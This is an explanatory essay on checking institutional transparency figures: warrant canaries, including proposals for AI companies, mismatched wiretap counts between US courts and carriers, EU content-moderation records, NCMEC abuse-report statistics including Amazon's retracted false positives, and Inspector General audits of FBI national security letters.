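A missing canary would be much stronger evidence of a secret order if companies reliably published their canaries on time, whereas making companies more willing to drop a canary after receiving an order would hardly help. This favors a strict format like the one Qubes uses. A fixed text lets software detect any change, and a published window for the next canary defines what counts as late. A company that wants to retire its canary could also announce this in an earlier one, while readers still have reason to trust it. But a strict format may carry a legal risk, because the clearer the signal, the easier it is for the government to argue that dropping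 the canary discloses the order.

An intact canary is more informative under the original assumptions. Of the 786 companies that keep theirs up, only two have received an order, so the probability that a company has received one falls from 2% to about 0.25%. But this result assumes that 90% of recipients take their canary down, which depends on the untested theory that a company is allowed to let its statement lapse. If the government could make every recipient keep its canary up, an intact one would prove nothing.

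### The British orders of 2025

In 2025 American lawmakers tried to draw a similar inference by asking companies directly. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, the government can issue a technical capability notice, an order to change a service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers on it. The recipient is not allowed to reveal that the notice exists. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* dates Apple's notice to January 2025. The notice targeted encrypted data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

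When Senator Ron Wyden's office asked Apple about the press reports, the company answered that if it had received a notice, British law would bar it from telling Congress. Google gave the same conditional answer. Martin noted in *Google refuses to deny it received encryption order from UK government* that companies without a notice were free to say so, which invited readers to infer that Google had received one. On 17 March, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, flatly denied receiving a notice. Wyden (2025) set out all three answers in a public letter to the US Director of National Intelligence on 28 July.

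Two days later Google told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it had not received a demand for a backdoor. If that was true, anyone who had taken a refusal to deny an order as proof of one would have been wrong about Google, though right about Apple. But Google did not say that it had received no notice at all, and a notice can require changes that a company wouldn't call a backdoor.

Readers can notice when a canary disappears because the company has published it before. But Google had published no earlier denial to withdraw, and lawyers at any large company might routinely recommend the conditional answer. If companies give that answer whether or not they have received an order, readers can learn nothing from it.

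Apple revealed more by turning off its strongest encryption option for iCloud in Britain than by anything it said. The Record noted that if a notice had prompted the decision, the company would have been barred from explaining it. Wexler had predicted signals of this kind in 2014, and one of her examples was a sudden withdrawal of Apple's encryption promises. Another was Lavabit, an email service whose founder shut it down after receiving secret orders and hinted at the reason. Companies rarely disable a security feature or close by accident, so false alarms are less likely than with a web page that somebody forgot to update.

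The clearest confirmation came from litigation. Apple challenged the government's powers before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where the government argued that even the existence of the claim should stay secret. The two judges, Singh and Johnson (2025), rejected that argument in April. In August American officials announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, and later that month a court filing described an order covering iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case in October. Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group that had brought its own case alongside Apple's, reported a second Apple challenge in August 2026.

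### Canaries for AI companies

The most prominent proposal for a canary at an AI company concerned its former staff. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. In May 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, invited anyone free of such an agreement to say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them.

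So few people replied that silence was very weak evidence. The post originally named several people in senior AI safety and policy jobs as possibly bound, but three had to be removed because they had never signed. One former employee commented that the duty to keep the agreement secret seemed to remain even after OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism, so they had to ask permission before mentioning the release. The legal theory behind warrant canaries also fits these agreements badly, because the First Amendment restrains the government, and a private contract might be able to require a false statement as well as silence.

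A proposal closer to the original idea came from a user of Venice, an AI service, who asked the company to publish a canary and supplied a text drafted by the chatbot DeepSeek. *Warrant Canary* would have Venice declare that it had received no secret orders, surrendered no keys and built no surveillance into its systems. Readers should assume a gag order if 30 days passed without an update. But Venice would also declare that it had never given user data to any third party, which could become false after one ordinary subpoena, even without a gag order. OpenAI could not truthfully publish that declaration because it has answered many such demands.

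Anthropic publishes a band instead. For 2024 it reported 0–99 national security demands, targeting 0–99 accounts, after the one-year delay required for the narrowest band. EFF reads a band as implying at least one demand. That inference is weaker for Anthropic than for Pinterest, which had published zeros first, because a cautious company might use a band from the start so that it never has to withdraw a zero.

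A large AI company would probably have to drop a canary about requests for user data early and permanently. A narrower statement might last longer, such as a quarterly declaration that no government had secretly ordered the company to weaken a model's safeguards, open stored conversations to direct searches, or hand over a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Qubes's statement about keys and backdoors is narrow in the same way. But a narrower statement covers rarer orders, so accidents account for more of the lapses. If one company in 1,000 received such an order each year, 90% of recipients dropped the canary, and only 1% of the others let it lapse, the probability that a missing canary meant an order would again be about 8%.

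Warrant canaries would not help with most of what AI companies publish about misuse, because a company that leaves out its banned accounts or its referrals to the police usually does so by choice rather than under a gag order.

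## Comparing two records of the same events

Readers of a warrant canary have to infer a secret demand from a missing sentence. They can check wiretap counts in the United States more directly, because the courts count the orders judges sign and the telephone companies count the orders they receive.

### 3,554 wiretaps or 10,712

The courts' Wiretap Report for 2014 listed 3,554 wiretaps. T-Mobile published its first transparency report on the day the courts' report came out, so all four major American carriers now had public totals for that year. Albert Gidari, a lawyer who specialised in electronic surveillance, added up the carriers' totals in Just Security's *Wiretap Numbers Don’t Add Up*. AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile had reported 10,712 wiretaps, three times as many as the courts.

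If anything, the carriers' total should have been the lower one, since it left out smaller telephone companies and every online service. Gidari's *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up* found the same pattern the following year, with 4,148 wiretaps in the courts' report for 2015 and 11,633 in the carriers' reports. He wrote that the gap had widened. The difference did grow, from 7,158 to 7,485, but the ratio fell from 3.0 to 2.8. Google and Facebook together received another 311 wiretap orders in 2015. Microsoft, Apple, Twitter and Yahoo did not separate wiretaps from other requests for content, so the full number was probably higher.

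In Just Security's *The Government's Wiretap Orders Still Don't Add Up*, Gidari tested innocent explanations that several people had offered him for the discrepancy. One was that carriers might count each extension of a wiretap as a new order, whereas the courts count an extended wiretap as a single order. In 2014, judges authorised 3,554 wiretaps, of which investigators installed 3,514. Adding all 1,532 extensions that the courts recorded that year brings the total to 5,046, which is still less than half of what the carriers reported.

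The explanation now looks weaker for Verizon. According to a footnote in Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* (2026), the company's earlier reports left out renewals on the same phone number. If Verizon was already leaving them out in 2014, extensions can't explain any of its share of the gap.

Timing explains even less of the difference. The courts count a wiretap in the year it ends and the carriers count it in the year they install it, so a wiretap that ran from December 2014 into January 2015 is in the carriers' 2014 figure but the courts' 2015 figure. The courts' 2014 figure also includes wiretaps that began in December 2013 and ended in January 2014. If orders last 30 days, about a twelfth of the year's total, or 300 wiretaps, would run past each New Year. The courts' total had changed by only 1% from the year before, so the number carried in from 2013 would nearly equal the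 number carried over into 2015.

Another suggestion was that police served one order on several carriers and each counted it. Gidari answered that the carriers said they were counting wiretaps they had carried out, and that a carrier cannot tap a suspect's phone if it is on another network. About 96% of the wiretaps were on mobile phones, each of which has one carrier.

He was less convincing about orders that cover several phones. The courts count such an order once, while a carrier may count every phone. Gidari replied that the courts' own table listed 3,552 devices or locations for the year, about one per order. But a figure so close to the number of orders suggests that the table puts each order under one type of location and doesn't count phones at all. The latest report seems to work this way, since U.S. Courts gives the number of *wiretaps* that specified no location (1,633 of the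 1,735 in 2025). If so, the table cannot show how many phones an average order covered, and the answer makes a large difference:

| Adjustment to the courts' figure for 2014 | Courts' figure | Carriers' wiretaps left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,554 | 7,158 |
| Leave out wiretaps never installed | 3,514 | 7,198 |
| Also count each extension as a new order | 5,046 | 5,666 |
| Also assume two phones for every order and extension | 10,092 | 620 |

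The last row is an assumption, and nobody has published the figure needed to confirm it. Without the extensions, the average order would have to cover three phones to close the gap. The nearest evidence is from Verizon, whose general orders and warrants in early 2026 covered an average of 1.8 phone numbers or other identifiers each, but that figure excludes wiretaps. Gidari conceded that multiple phones could account for some of the discrepancy and that the carriers should explain what they count as a wiretap. His comparison proves that the two sets of figures measure different things, but not that thousands of wiretaps went unreported.

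There is still good reason to think that some wiretaps are missing from the courts' count. In 2014 prosecutors failed to file the required report on 1,081 wiretaps that judges had told the administrators about, nearly a third of the year's total. Because the judges had reported them, those wiretaps are probably already in the 3,554 and don't help explain the gap. But if prosecutors fail to report so often, some judges may fail too, and a wiretap that neither reports is left out of the courts' count. Gidari also described a state prosecutor who forged a judge's signature and tapped the phone of her boyfriend, a detective, for a year. The carrier presumably counted that order when it arrived, and the courts could not have known about it. Such cases must be far too rare to explain a gap of thousands.

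### Why the courts' figure is unreliable

After Senator Ron Wyden asked for reforms in 2017, the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research branch, investigated the courts' own Wiretap Report through focus groups and surveys between 2019 and 2021. It consulted judges and prosecutors in one group, and academics, lawyers, civil rights advocates and congressional staff in another. According to The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight*, all the participants said the report was consistently inaccurate.

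The participants said the reports had no common template. Some didn't know whether adding a phone to an investigation called for a new wiretap or an extension of the old one. Courts and prosecutors may therefore not have counted phones consistently either, which would affect Gidari's comparison. The forms listed outdated technologies, and state prosecutors said nobody had trained them to fill the forms in.

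Nobody corrected the mistakes. The administrators gave no feedback on errors or omissions, and they had no power to demand a missing report or penalise an official who refused to file one. Gidari, who took part in the study, was surprised to learn that some states refused to report. Stephen Smith, a retired federal magistrate judge who also took part, had noticed that many large cities reported fewer wiretaps than small communities and that some reported none. He told The Markup he found it hard to believe that there were no wiretaps in Dallas.

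Gidari and Smith had criticised the report for years, so their views are no surprise. Judges and prosecutors file the reports, so their agreement with Gidari and Smith is more telling. The study explains how wiretaps could be left out of the count, but focus groups can't establish how many were.

The latest figures suggest that some of this persists. Forty-four states have laws that allow wiretaps, but only 24 reported any for 2025. The other 20 may have had none, or their officials may not have reported them, and readers can't tell which from the courts' report.

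The 2025 figures don't clearly show whether the gap between the carriers and the courts is as wide as it was. The courts reported 1,735 wiretaps for the year. Verizon reported 605, and AT&T's *Transparency Report* gives 544 for the second half alone. If AT&T's first half was similar, the two carriers' total was about 1,690, nearly the courts' figure for the whole country. T-Mobile, which has since absorbed Sprint, also receives wiretap orders, so the carriers' total is very probably still larger than the courts'. It would be three times as large only if T-Mobile accounted for about 3,500.

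Future comparisons should be easier because Verizon now counts renewals. It reported 598 wiretaps for the first half of 2026, after 314 and 291 in the two halves of 2025. Verizon took over two smaller companies in January, but if new orders stayed at about 300, renewals account for nearly all of the rise. Someone who read only the table would think that wiretapping had doubled. Because Verizon's new count includes renewals, it should be compared with the courts' wiretaps plus extensions (2,977 in 2025) instead of wiretaps alone (1,735).

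### Platforms that disagree with themselves

A similar comparison is possible for content moderation in the European Union, except that each company supplies both records. When a large platform removes a post or suspends an account, the Digital Services Act requires it to send a "statement of reasons" to a public database run by the European Commission. The statement gives the kind of violation, the date, and whether software made the decision, without identifying the user. The platform also publishes a report with totals twice a year, so anyone can add up the statements and check them against the report.

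Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for eight social networks over the second half of 2025, the first period in which all of them had to use the same template for their reports. They collected 630 million statements. Most moderation consists of actions that a platform takes on its own initiative to enforce its own rules, and for these the two records compare as follows:

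| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

YouTube's report and the database agree to within 2% on advertisements, but for other content the report lists about 176 times as many actions. The company can evidently produce matching records when it wants to or when its systems allow it, so the mismatch probably comes from a difference in software or in how the rules were interpreted, though the study could not confirm this.

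Mislabelled entries explain part of Snapchat's gap. The database lists 1.76 million Snapchat actions as responses to outsiders' notices of illegal content, while Snapchat's own report lists only 2,961. Perhaps Snapchat put ordinary user complaints under this heading in one record and not in the other. Even if all 1.76 million belonged with Snapchat's own-initiative actions, the database would hold about 2.4 million actions, and more than 17 million would still be missing.

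Late filing doesn't seem to explain TikTok's gap either. Its statements reached the database a median of 17.6 days after the decision, and on 36 days it sent none. The study would therefore have missed decisions from late December but included decisions from late June, much as wiretaps can cross the New Year at either end of a reporting year. The missing 90 million actions amount to two months of TikTok's moderation, so late filing could account for them only if TikTok's backlog had grown by that much during the period.

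X sent the database statements only about illegal content and left out the enforcement of its own rules. This problem was already present in the database's first 100 days. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) found 466,400 statements from X in that period, while X claimed 2.05 million actions over only 54 days in its own report.

The difference also doesn't always run in the same direction. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared the number of accounts that Instagram said it had terminated with the number in the database. Instagram's second report had 6.3 million more than the database, and its third had 5.4 million more. In the fourth, the database had 5.3 million more than the report. The likelier cause is that the records count different things, since the reports refer to "terminations" and the database to "restrictions".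 If Instagram had consistently hidden terminations from one record, that record would have had the lower count each time. Instagram also generated some of its database entries afterwards from system logs, according to its own risk assessment.

Sekwenz and colleagues also found that the categories in Instagram's first report added up to 71.4 million fewer removals than the report's total of 76.3 million. They treated this as an inconsistency, but the total included "other violations", which the report did not list separately. Instagram's next report added a row for spam, with 29.6 million removals. The first report's arithmetic may therefore have been correct, though readers could not see what 94% of the removals were for.

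Some mismatches arise because the same term has two meanings. Snapchat's early entries attributed hundreds of notices to "trusted flaggers", which under European law are organisations appointed by national regulators, but no regulator had appointed any yet. Snapchat's staff had apparently confused them with members of the company's own programme of the same name. TikTok's share of automated removals was 95% in its early entries and 45% in its report, although the two covered somewhat different periods.

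When a platform's report lists far more actions than the database, the report is probably more accurate. YouTube has little apparent reason to invent 30 million removals, but its software could plausibly fail to send 30 million statements. A report could also count one decision several times, for instance once for an account and again for each of its videos. Trujillo and colleagues left open which record was more accurate. The same law also requires audits, which are a separate check.

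In one case, an outside number did show which side was wrong. Google reported 47 million monthly YouTube users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Trujillo and colleagues added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly foreign tourists, since either could count as users, and YouTube's figure was still 65% above the total. Google blamed the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, but its figures were for signed-in users. The country's population limits how high an accurate count can be, even though it isn't a record of YouTube's users.

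### When the sender and the receiver agree

The number of reports AI companies make about child sexual abuse material is one of their few misuse figures that another organisation also records. US law requires companies to report such material to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, counts the reports it receives.

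OpenAI said it sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* notes that the *New York Times*, drawing on NCMEC's data, gave about 75,000 for the same period. This is the closest agreement between two organisations in any of these comparisons, and it is good evidence that OpenAI sent the reports it claimed. Reports are also much easier to count than wiretaps, because one computer submits each report and another logs it.

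The check is harder to extend to all of 2025. NCMEC publishes its totals by company once a year, while OpenAI publishes every six months, so a reader has to add OpenAI's two half-year totals. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, released NCMEC's 2025 figures for eight companies with poor reporting. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* lists X.AI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, with more than 135,000 reports and Amazon AI Services with more than 1.1 million, but the eight companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

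Amazon's own figure for the year was 1,098,047, so the sender's and receiver's counts agreed here too. But almost none of those reports concerned actual abuse material, and none concerned AI-generated images, which most readers assumed they were about.

### Amazon and the "Generative AI" box

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in the whole of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The newspaper's headline said AI-generated images of child abuse were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. A later NCMEC blog post was worded more carefully but didn't explain what the number covered.

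The explanation came in January 2026 from a Bloomberg investigation, which The Star carried as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had been scanning images from the public web before using them to train its AI models. Its software compared each image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and Amazon reported every match to NCMEC. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports in those six months therefore did not concern AI-generated images.

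Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed NCMEC and several companies about the form a year earlier, wrote to NCMEC that the box was partly to blame. A company might tick it because a user had generated an abuse image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an existing photograph to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it because it had found suspected images in training data. Companies could explain their reasons in a text field, but Amazon's reports contained very little information. NCMEC replied that the reports included neither the image nor its fingerprint. It was rebuilding its systems to allow more detail, it said, but companies would still decide how much to provide.

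Amazon told Engadget, in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned only the week before that many of the matches were false. Both accounts may be true, since the warning Amazon describes was about missing detail, not false matches. Still, reports from Amazon AI Services rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025, and the public waited six months for an explanation.

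Amazon had set its software to accept loose matches to avoid missing anything. In January, Pfefferkorn took most of the reports to be matches with known abuse images, though she noted that many might be false. In an April letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that its staff had reviewed the reports from 2025 and confirmed 4,376 of them as abuse material. The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted them.

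Before April, the two records each showed about 1.1 million reports, so an outsider who compared them might well have concluded that the figure was sound. It was a correct count of the reports sent, but the error was in what Amazon's software had put into them. The error became known only after journalists asked questions, a senator demanded answers and Amazon's staff looked at the images. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon's staff now check each match from the public web before reporting it.

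Amazon and NCMEC are also less separate than the courts and the telephone companies. Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board and gives it millions of dollars in cloud-computing credits. There is no sign that these ties softened NCMEC's treatment of Amazon, which it criticised publicly and named on a list of companies with poor reporting. But an auditor with such ties to a client would have to disclose them.

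### What the 1.5 million reports contained

NCMEC published a fuller breakdown in March 2026. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts the number of reports with some connection to generative AI at more than 1.5 million for 2025 and divides them like this:

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025, at least |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information to act on | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
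| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users who used AI tools on abuse files without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Some connection to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

These categories add up to about 1.43 million, so some 70,000 reports are missing from the breakdown, unless NCMEC rounded the total up. Without Amazon's reports, between 330,000 and 400,000 remain, still several times the 67,000 in 2024. AI-related reports therefore rose steeply, but by less than the headlines of July 2025 implied. Pfefferkorn had concluded in January that there were very few reports of AI-generated material, partly because the head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent AI-related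 reports in "really, really small volumes". That remark is hard to reconcile with the 75,000 reports that OpenAI alone had sent by June, unless she was speaking only of training data.

The breakdown also gives a rough check on OpenAI's full year. If all of X.AI's 135,000 reports counted as AI-related, they and OpenAI's 75,000 from the first half make up 210,000 of the total without Amazon, which leaves between 120,000 and 190,000 for OpenAI's second half and every other company. OpenAI reported 126,597 for the first half of 2026. A second-half figure between its two published half-years would fit, although it would account for most of the remainder if that remainder is close to 120,000.

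NCMEC's choice of heading still matters. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material, which is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. About four-fifths of these reports concern users who put an abuse file into an AI tool without a written request, and it is unclear from the description how many of them were trying to create a new image. All of these users may have committed serious crimes, but someone who wants to know how often people generate such images with AI could choose 7,000 or 182,000 from the same data.

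Amazon's reports made AI-generated material look far more common than it was, but companies' labels on individual files made it look much rarer. Since October 2023 the form has let companies mark a particular image or video as AI-generated. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says that companies had marked just over 11,000 files by the end of 2025, whereas its staff had identified more than 158,000 among the files they received, about 14 times as many. NCMEC could correct the undercount because it had the files, but it could not correct the overcount in Amazon's reports because Amazon had not sent any files.

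X.AI's total of 135,000 reports also doesn't show how many the police could use. According to the Judiciary Committee, more than 90% of X.AI's reports originally contained too little information about the user for the police to act on them. X.AI later resent all of its past reports with more information, and the total would be inflated if NCMEC counted the corrected versions as new.

Abuse that a company never detects, or decides not to report, appears in neither its own figures nor NCMEC's count of the reports it sent. NCMEC found one such gap at Roblox, the children's gaming platform, because members of the public had sent it many reports about groups that push children into harming themselves, while Roblox had sent very few by comparison. A child approached by a stranger on Roblox, or the child's parents, can report it to NCMEC directly. But when somebody privately asks a chatbot to alter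 a photograph, usually only that person and the company can report it.

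## What inspectors found when they opened the files

Amazon's errors became clear only when its staff looked at the images behind the count. The closest equivalent for government demands is a series of reviews by the US Justice Department's Inspector General, who works outside the FBI's chain of command and can read its case files. Congress ordered the first reviews of national security letters (NSLs) in 2006, and the Inspector General conducted further reviews until 2014.

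### Seventy-seven case files

Twice a year the Justice Department sent Congress a classified report on how many requests the FBI had made by national security letter (NSL). The figures came from a database that the FBI's lawyers kept. To test it, the inspectors went to the field offices in Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco, all among the eight heaviest users of NSLs. They read 77 case files, some of which filled 20 or 30 boxes, and compared the 293 letters in them with the database.

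Inspector General Fine reported the results to Congress in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (2007). The files contained about 17% more letters and about 22% more requests than the database showed. One letter can contain requests about many telephone numbers or bank accounts, and staff often entered the wrong number of requests. The inspectors counted 194 requests in 21 of the letters, where the database showed 36. In nine other letters they counted 18, where the database showed 38. Errors in both directions suggest carelessness more than concealment, though the undercounts were much larger.

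The inspectors also looked for violations of the law or of the FBI's rules. FBI staff were supposed to report these to headquarters, and from 2003 to 2005 the whole bureau, with 56 field offices, had reported 26 possible violations involving NSLs. In the 77 files they examined, the inspectors found another 22 that had gone unreported. In one case an agent had sent a letter after the investigation's authorisation had lapsed. In others, agents investigating espionage had asked for full credit reports, which the law allowed only in terrorism cases. Ten of the 22 began with a mistake by the company that received the letter, such as sending call records for a longer period than the FBI had asked for.

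Fine said the inspectors had found no deliberate violations. He blamed confusion, sloppiness, poor training and weak supervision. This weakens the case for relying on self-reporting, because an agent who doesn't know a rule can't report having broken it.

### Why the database was wrong

The inspectors traced the undercount to several ordinary faults:

| Fault | Effect on the figures for 2003–05 |
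|---|---|
| Field offices entered letters late | Almost 4,600 requests never reached Congress |
| Staff left dates blank or mistyped them, for example "12/31/203" | Another 477 requests dropped out |
| The database filled in "0" requests unless someone changed it | Some letters counted as no requests at all |
| The database assumed that some targets were foreigners | In 26 of 212 cases checked, it listed an American as a foreigner |
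| The database malfunctioned | An unknown number of entries disappeared, most of them from 2004 |

Late entry lowered the totals so much because each report to Congress covered only one six-month period. If an office entered a January letter in August, the letter missed the first report, and its date excluded it from the second. The FBI eventually had the letter in its database but never included it in a total sent to Congress.

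The FBI also did not require staff to keep signed copies of the letters they sent. Fine said this prevented a comprehensive audit of whether the letters met the legal requirements.

The Inspector General tried to estimate the loss for the whole FBI by comparing the database with the totals already sent to Congress. The comparison suggested that about 8,850 requests, or 6%, were missing from the database. This is much lower than 22%, probably because both records came from the same data entry. The comparison could detect entries that had disappeared after the FBI reported them, but letters that nobody had ever entered were missing from both records, so the inspectors could find them only in the files.

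### Exigent letters

Some requests were missing from the count because the FBI had obtained the records without an NSL. A headquarters unit that analysed telephone records instead used "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency and said that prosecutors already had a request for subpoenas. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) reported that the unit sent at least 722 of these letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Many of the emergencies did not exist, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

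Employees of three telephone companies worked in the unit's own office, with access to their companies' databases. One senior official compared this arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". The company employees sometimes drafted the exigent letters for FBI staff to sign. Often there was no letter, and FBI staff asked for records by email, by telephone, in person or on post-it notes. At times they just looked at a company employee's screen, which they called a "sneak peek".

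The inspectors linked these informal requests to at least 3,500 telephone numbers, but the FBI's records were too poor to establish the total. The FBI had kept no log of whether proper legal process followed the exigent letters and relied on the telephone companies to track that. The companies kept better records than the FBI, unlike in the case of Vodafone's direct links, but when someone only glanced at records on a screen, often neither side recorded it.

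In 2006, after the Inspector General had started asking questions, the FBI began issuing "blanket" NSLs to cover records it already had. It issued 11, eight of which dealt with more than 1,500 telephone numbers. None mentioned that the FBI already held the records, in some cases for more than three years. Adding these letters to the official count would have made it look more complete, but would have put the requests in the wrong year and hidden how the FBI had made them.

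Fine concluded that after March 2007 the FBI took reasonable steps to correct the problems. It banned exigent letters, moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices and deleted the records for nearly a fifth of the numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters.

### What a sample can prove

The inspectors found 22 violations in 293 letters, a rate of 7.5%. They had picked the files by hand to include terrorism and espionage cases, open and closed investigations, and early and advanced stages. Auditors call this a judgmental sample. It is a good way to find out what kinds of things go wrong, but it can't put a limit on how often they go wrong. The 7.5% rate therefore can't be applied to the whole FBI. For the same reason, 22% of the 143,000 requests in the official figures, or some 31,000, is not a reliable estimate of how many were missing. Busy offices might make more mistakes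 because their staff are rushed, or fewer because their staff have more practice. Fine told Congress he had no reason to think the four offices were unusual, but this was his judgement rather than a measurement.

A random sample does allow a limit. Suppose an auditor draws 300 records at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, each record would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be

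0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

If the rate were 1% or higher, a sample this clean would turn up at most about one time in 20, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this limit by dividing three by the number of records checked. Sixty clean records give a limit of 5%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The limit is nearly the same whether the company holds 50,000 records or 50 million, so checking a very large count need not be very expensive.

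After the first review, the FBI's own inspectors examined a random 10% of the national security investigations that had been active in its field offices between 2003 and 2006, which provided an unusually direct test of the hand-picked sample. *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders* (Fine, 2008) reports that the inspectors found violations at a rate of 9.43%, compared with 7.5% in the hand-picked files, so the Inspector General's estimate had been a little low but not misleading. The inspectors found at least 640 possible violations, which suggests up to 6,400 across all the letters. FBI staff had reported at most 12 of the 640 to headquarters, or fewer than 2%.

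The 9.43% is probably too low as well. Inspectors for the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) went to Baltimore, Miami and Washington to reread files that the FBI's inspectors had already checked. Fine reported that the FBI's team had missed some violations. The team also couldn't find the records companies had sent in reply to many of the letters, so it could not tell whether those companies had sent too much. The rule of three assumes that the records are available and that the person reading them will recognise an error.

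Checking files also can't reveal events that left no record. Suppose an agency made 1,000 requests, 900 by letter and 100 on post-it notes that it then threw away. An auditor who sampled 300 of the letters, or read all 900, could find every one in order without learning that a tenth of the requests were missing. Finding those requires a source outside the files, such as the telephone companies' logs or interviews with the people who wrote the notes. For AI companies, a random sample of banned accounts could show how many of the bans fitted the stated reason, but not how many abusive accounts the company never noticed.

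### Was the count repaired?

In January 2008, the FBI replaced the old database with a system that staff had to use to write nearly all their NSLs. It blocked agents from requesting full credit reports in espionage cases, routed each letter to a lawyer and a supervisor, and collected the figures for Congress as the agent filled in the form. This design is probably the most useful lesson for a company that wants a reliable count, because staff who can't send a letter without creating the record don't have to remember to enter it later.

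The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014) found that compliance had improved substantially. The count had improved too, but the inspectors still found discrepancies. They asked the FBI for a list of every request from 2008 and 2009 and compared it with the totals the Justice Department had given Congress. Although both came from the new system, the totals given to Congress were lower by 134 requests for 2008 and by 1,755 for 2009, when the official total was 30,442.

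The FBI manager in charge of the system said the two sets of figures came from different search tools. The inspectors weren't convinced, because two searches for the same thing in the same system should give nearly the same answer. After reading a draft of the review, the FBI also said the inspectors' list left out cases marked "sensitive". But that would have made the inspectors' total lower than the total reported to Congress, and it was higher. The inspectors concluded that nobody could tell which figure was wrong without an audit of the system.

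The new system also didn't cover a small number of letters that staff still wrote by hand. Staff had to notify headquarters of each one so that it could be counted. FBI inspectors found that in 2009 field offices had failed to report a significant share of these letters. The percentage is blacked out in the public version of the review.

The FBI replied that aiming for 100% accuracy would create "an undue administrative burden" without matching benefits. That is reasonable for a figure Congress uses to follow broad trends. An error of about 6% in 2009 could not have hidden the fall from 49,425 requests in 2006. Some FBI staff thought the fall was partly due to the scrutiny, because agents had switched to other tools where they could. If so, the total would have misled a reader who took it as a measure of how much the FBI was investigating, even though it was roughly right.

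Reported violations also rose under scrutiny. FBI staff reported 84 possible violations for 2006, compared with 26 for the previous three years combined. Fine attributed much of the increase to better training and to his office's review, which was under way at the time. A company that starts looking harder for its own mistakes will probably report more of them for a while, and readers who punish it for that will discourage it from looking.

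By August 2014, the FBI and the Justice Department had carried out 31 of the 41 recommendations from earlier reviews, according to a summary by the department's Office of the Inspector General. The office added 10 new recommendations. Its review was thorough, but it came out more than four years after the period it covered.

Self-reporting remains a problem in other areas of the FBI's work. GAO (2026), the congressional watchdog, examined the FBI's "assessments", preliminary inquiries that the bureau can open with less evidence than a full investigation requires. The FBI still relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules, and acknowledges that this probably undercounts the breaches. The Justice Department also audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office, but only about once every four years.

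Official statistics now include some results from sample checks. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and the FBI may search part of that material for information about Americans. It must label any search made only to find evidence of a crime. Justice Department lawyers review samples of searches for missing labels. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reported that they found none between December 2024 and November 2025. How reassuring this is depends on how many searches they sampled and how they chose them. If they had checked 300 at random, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

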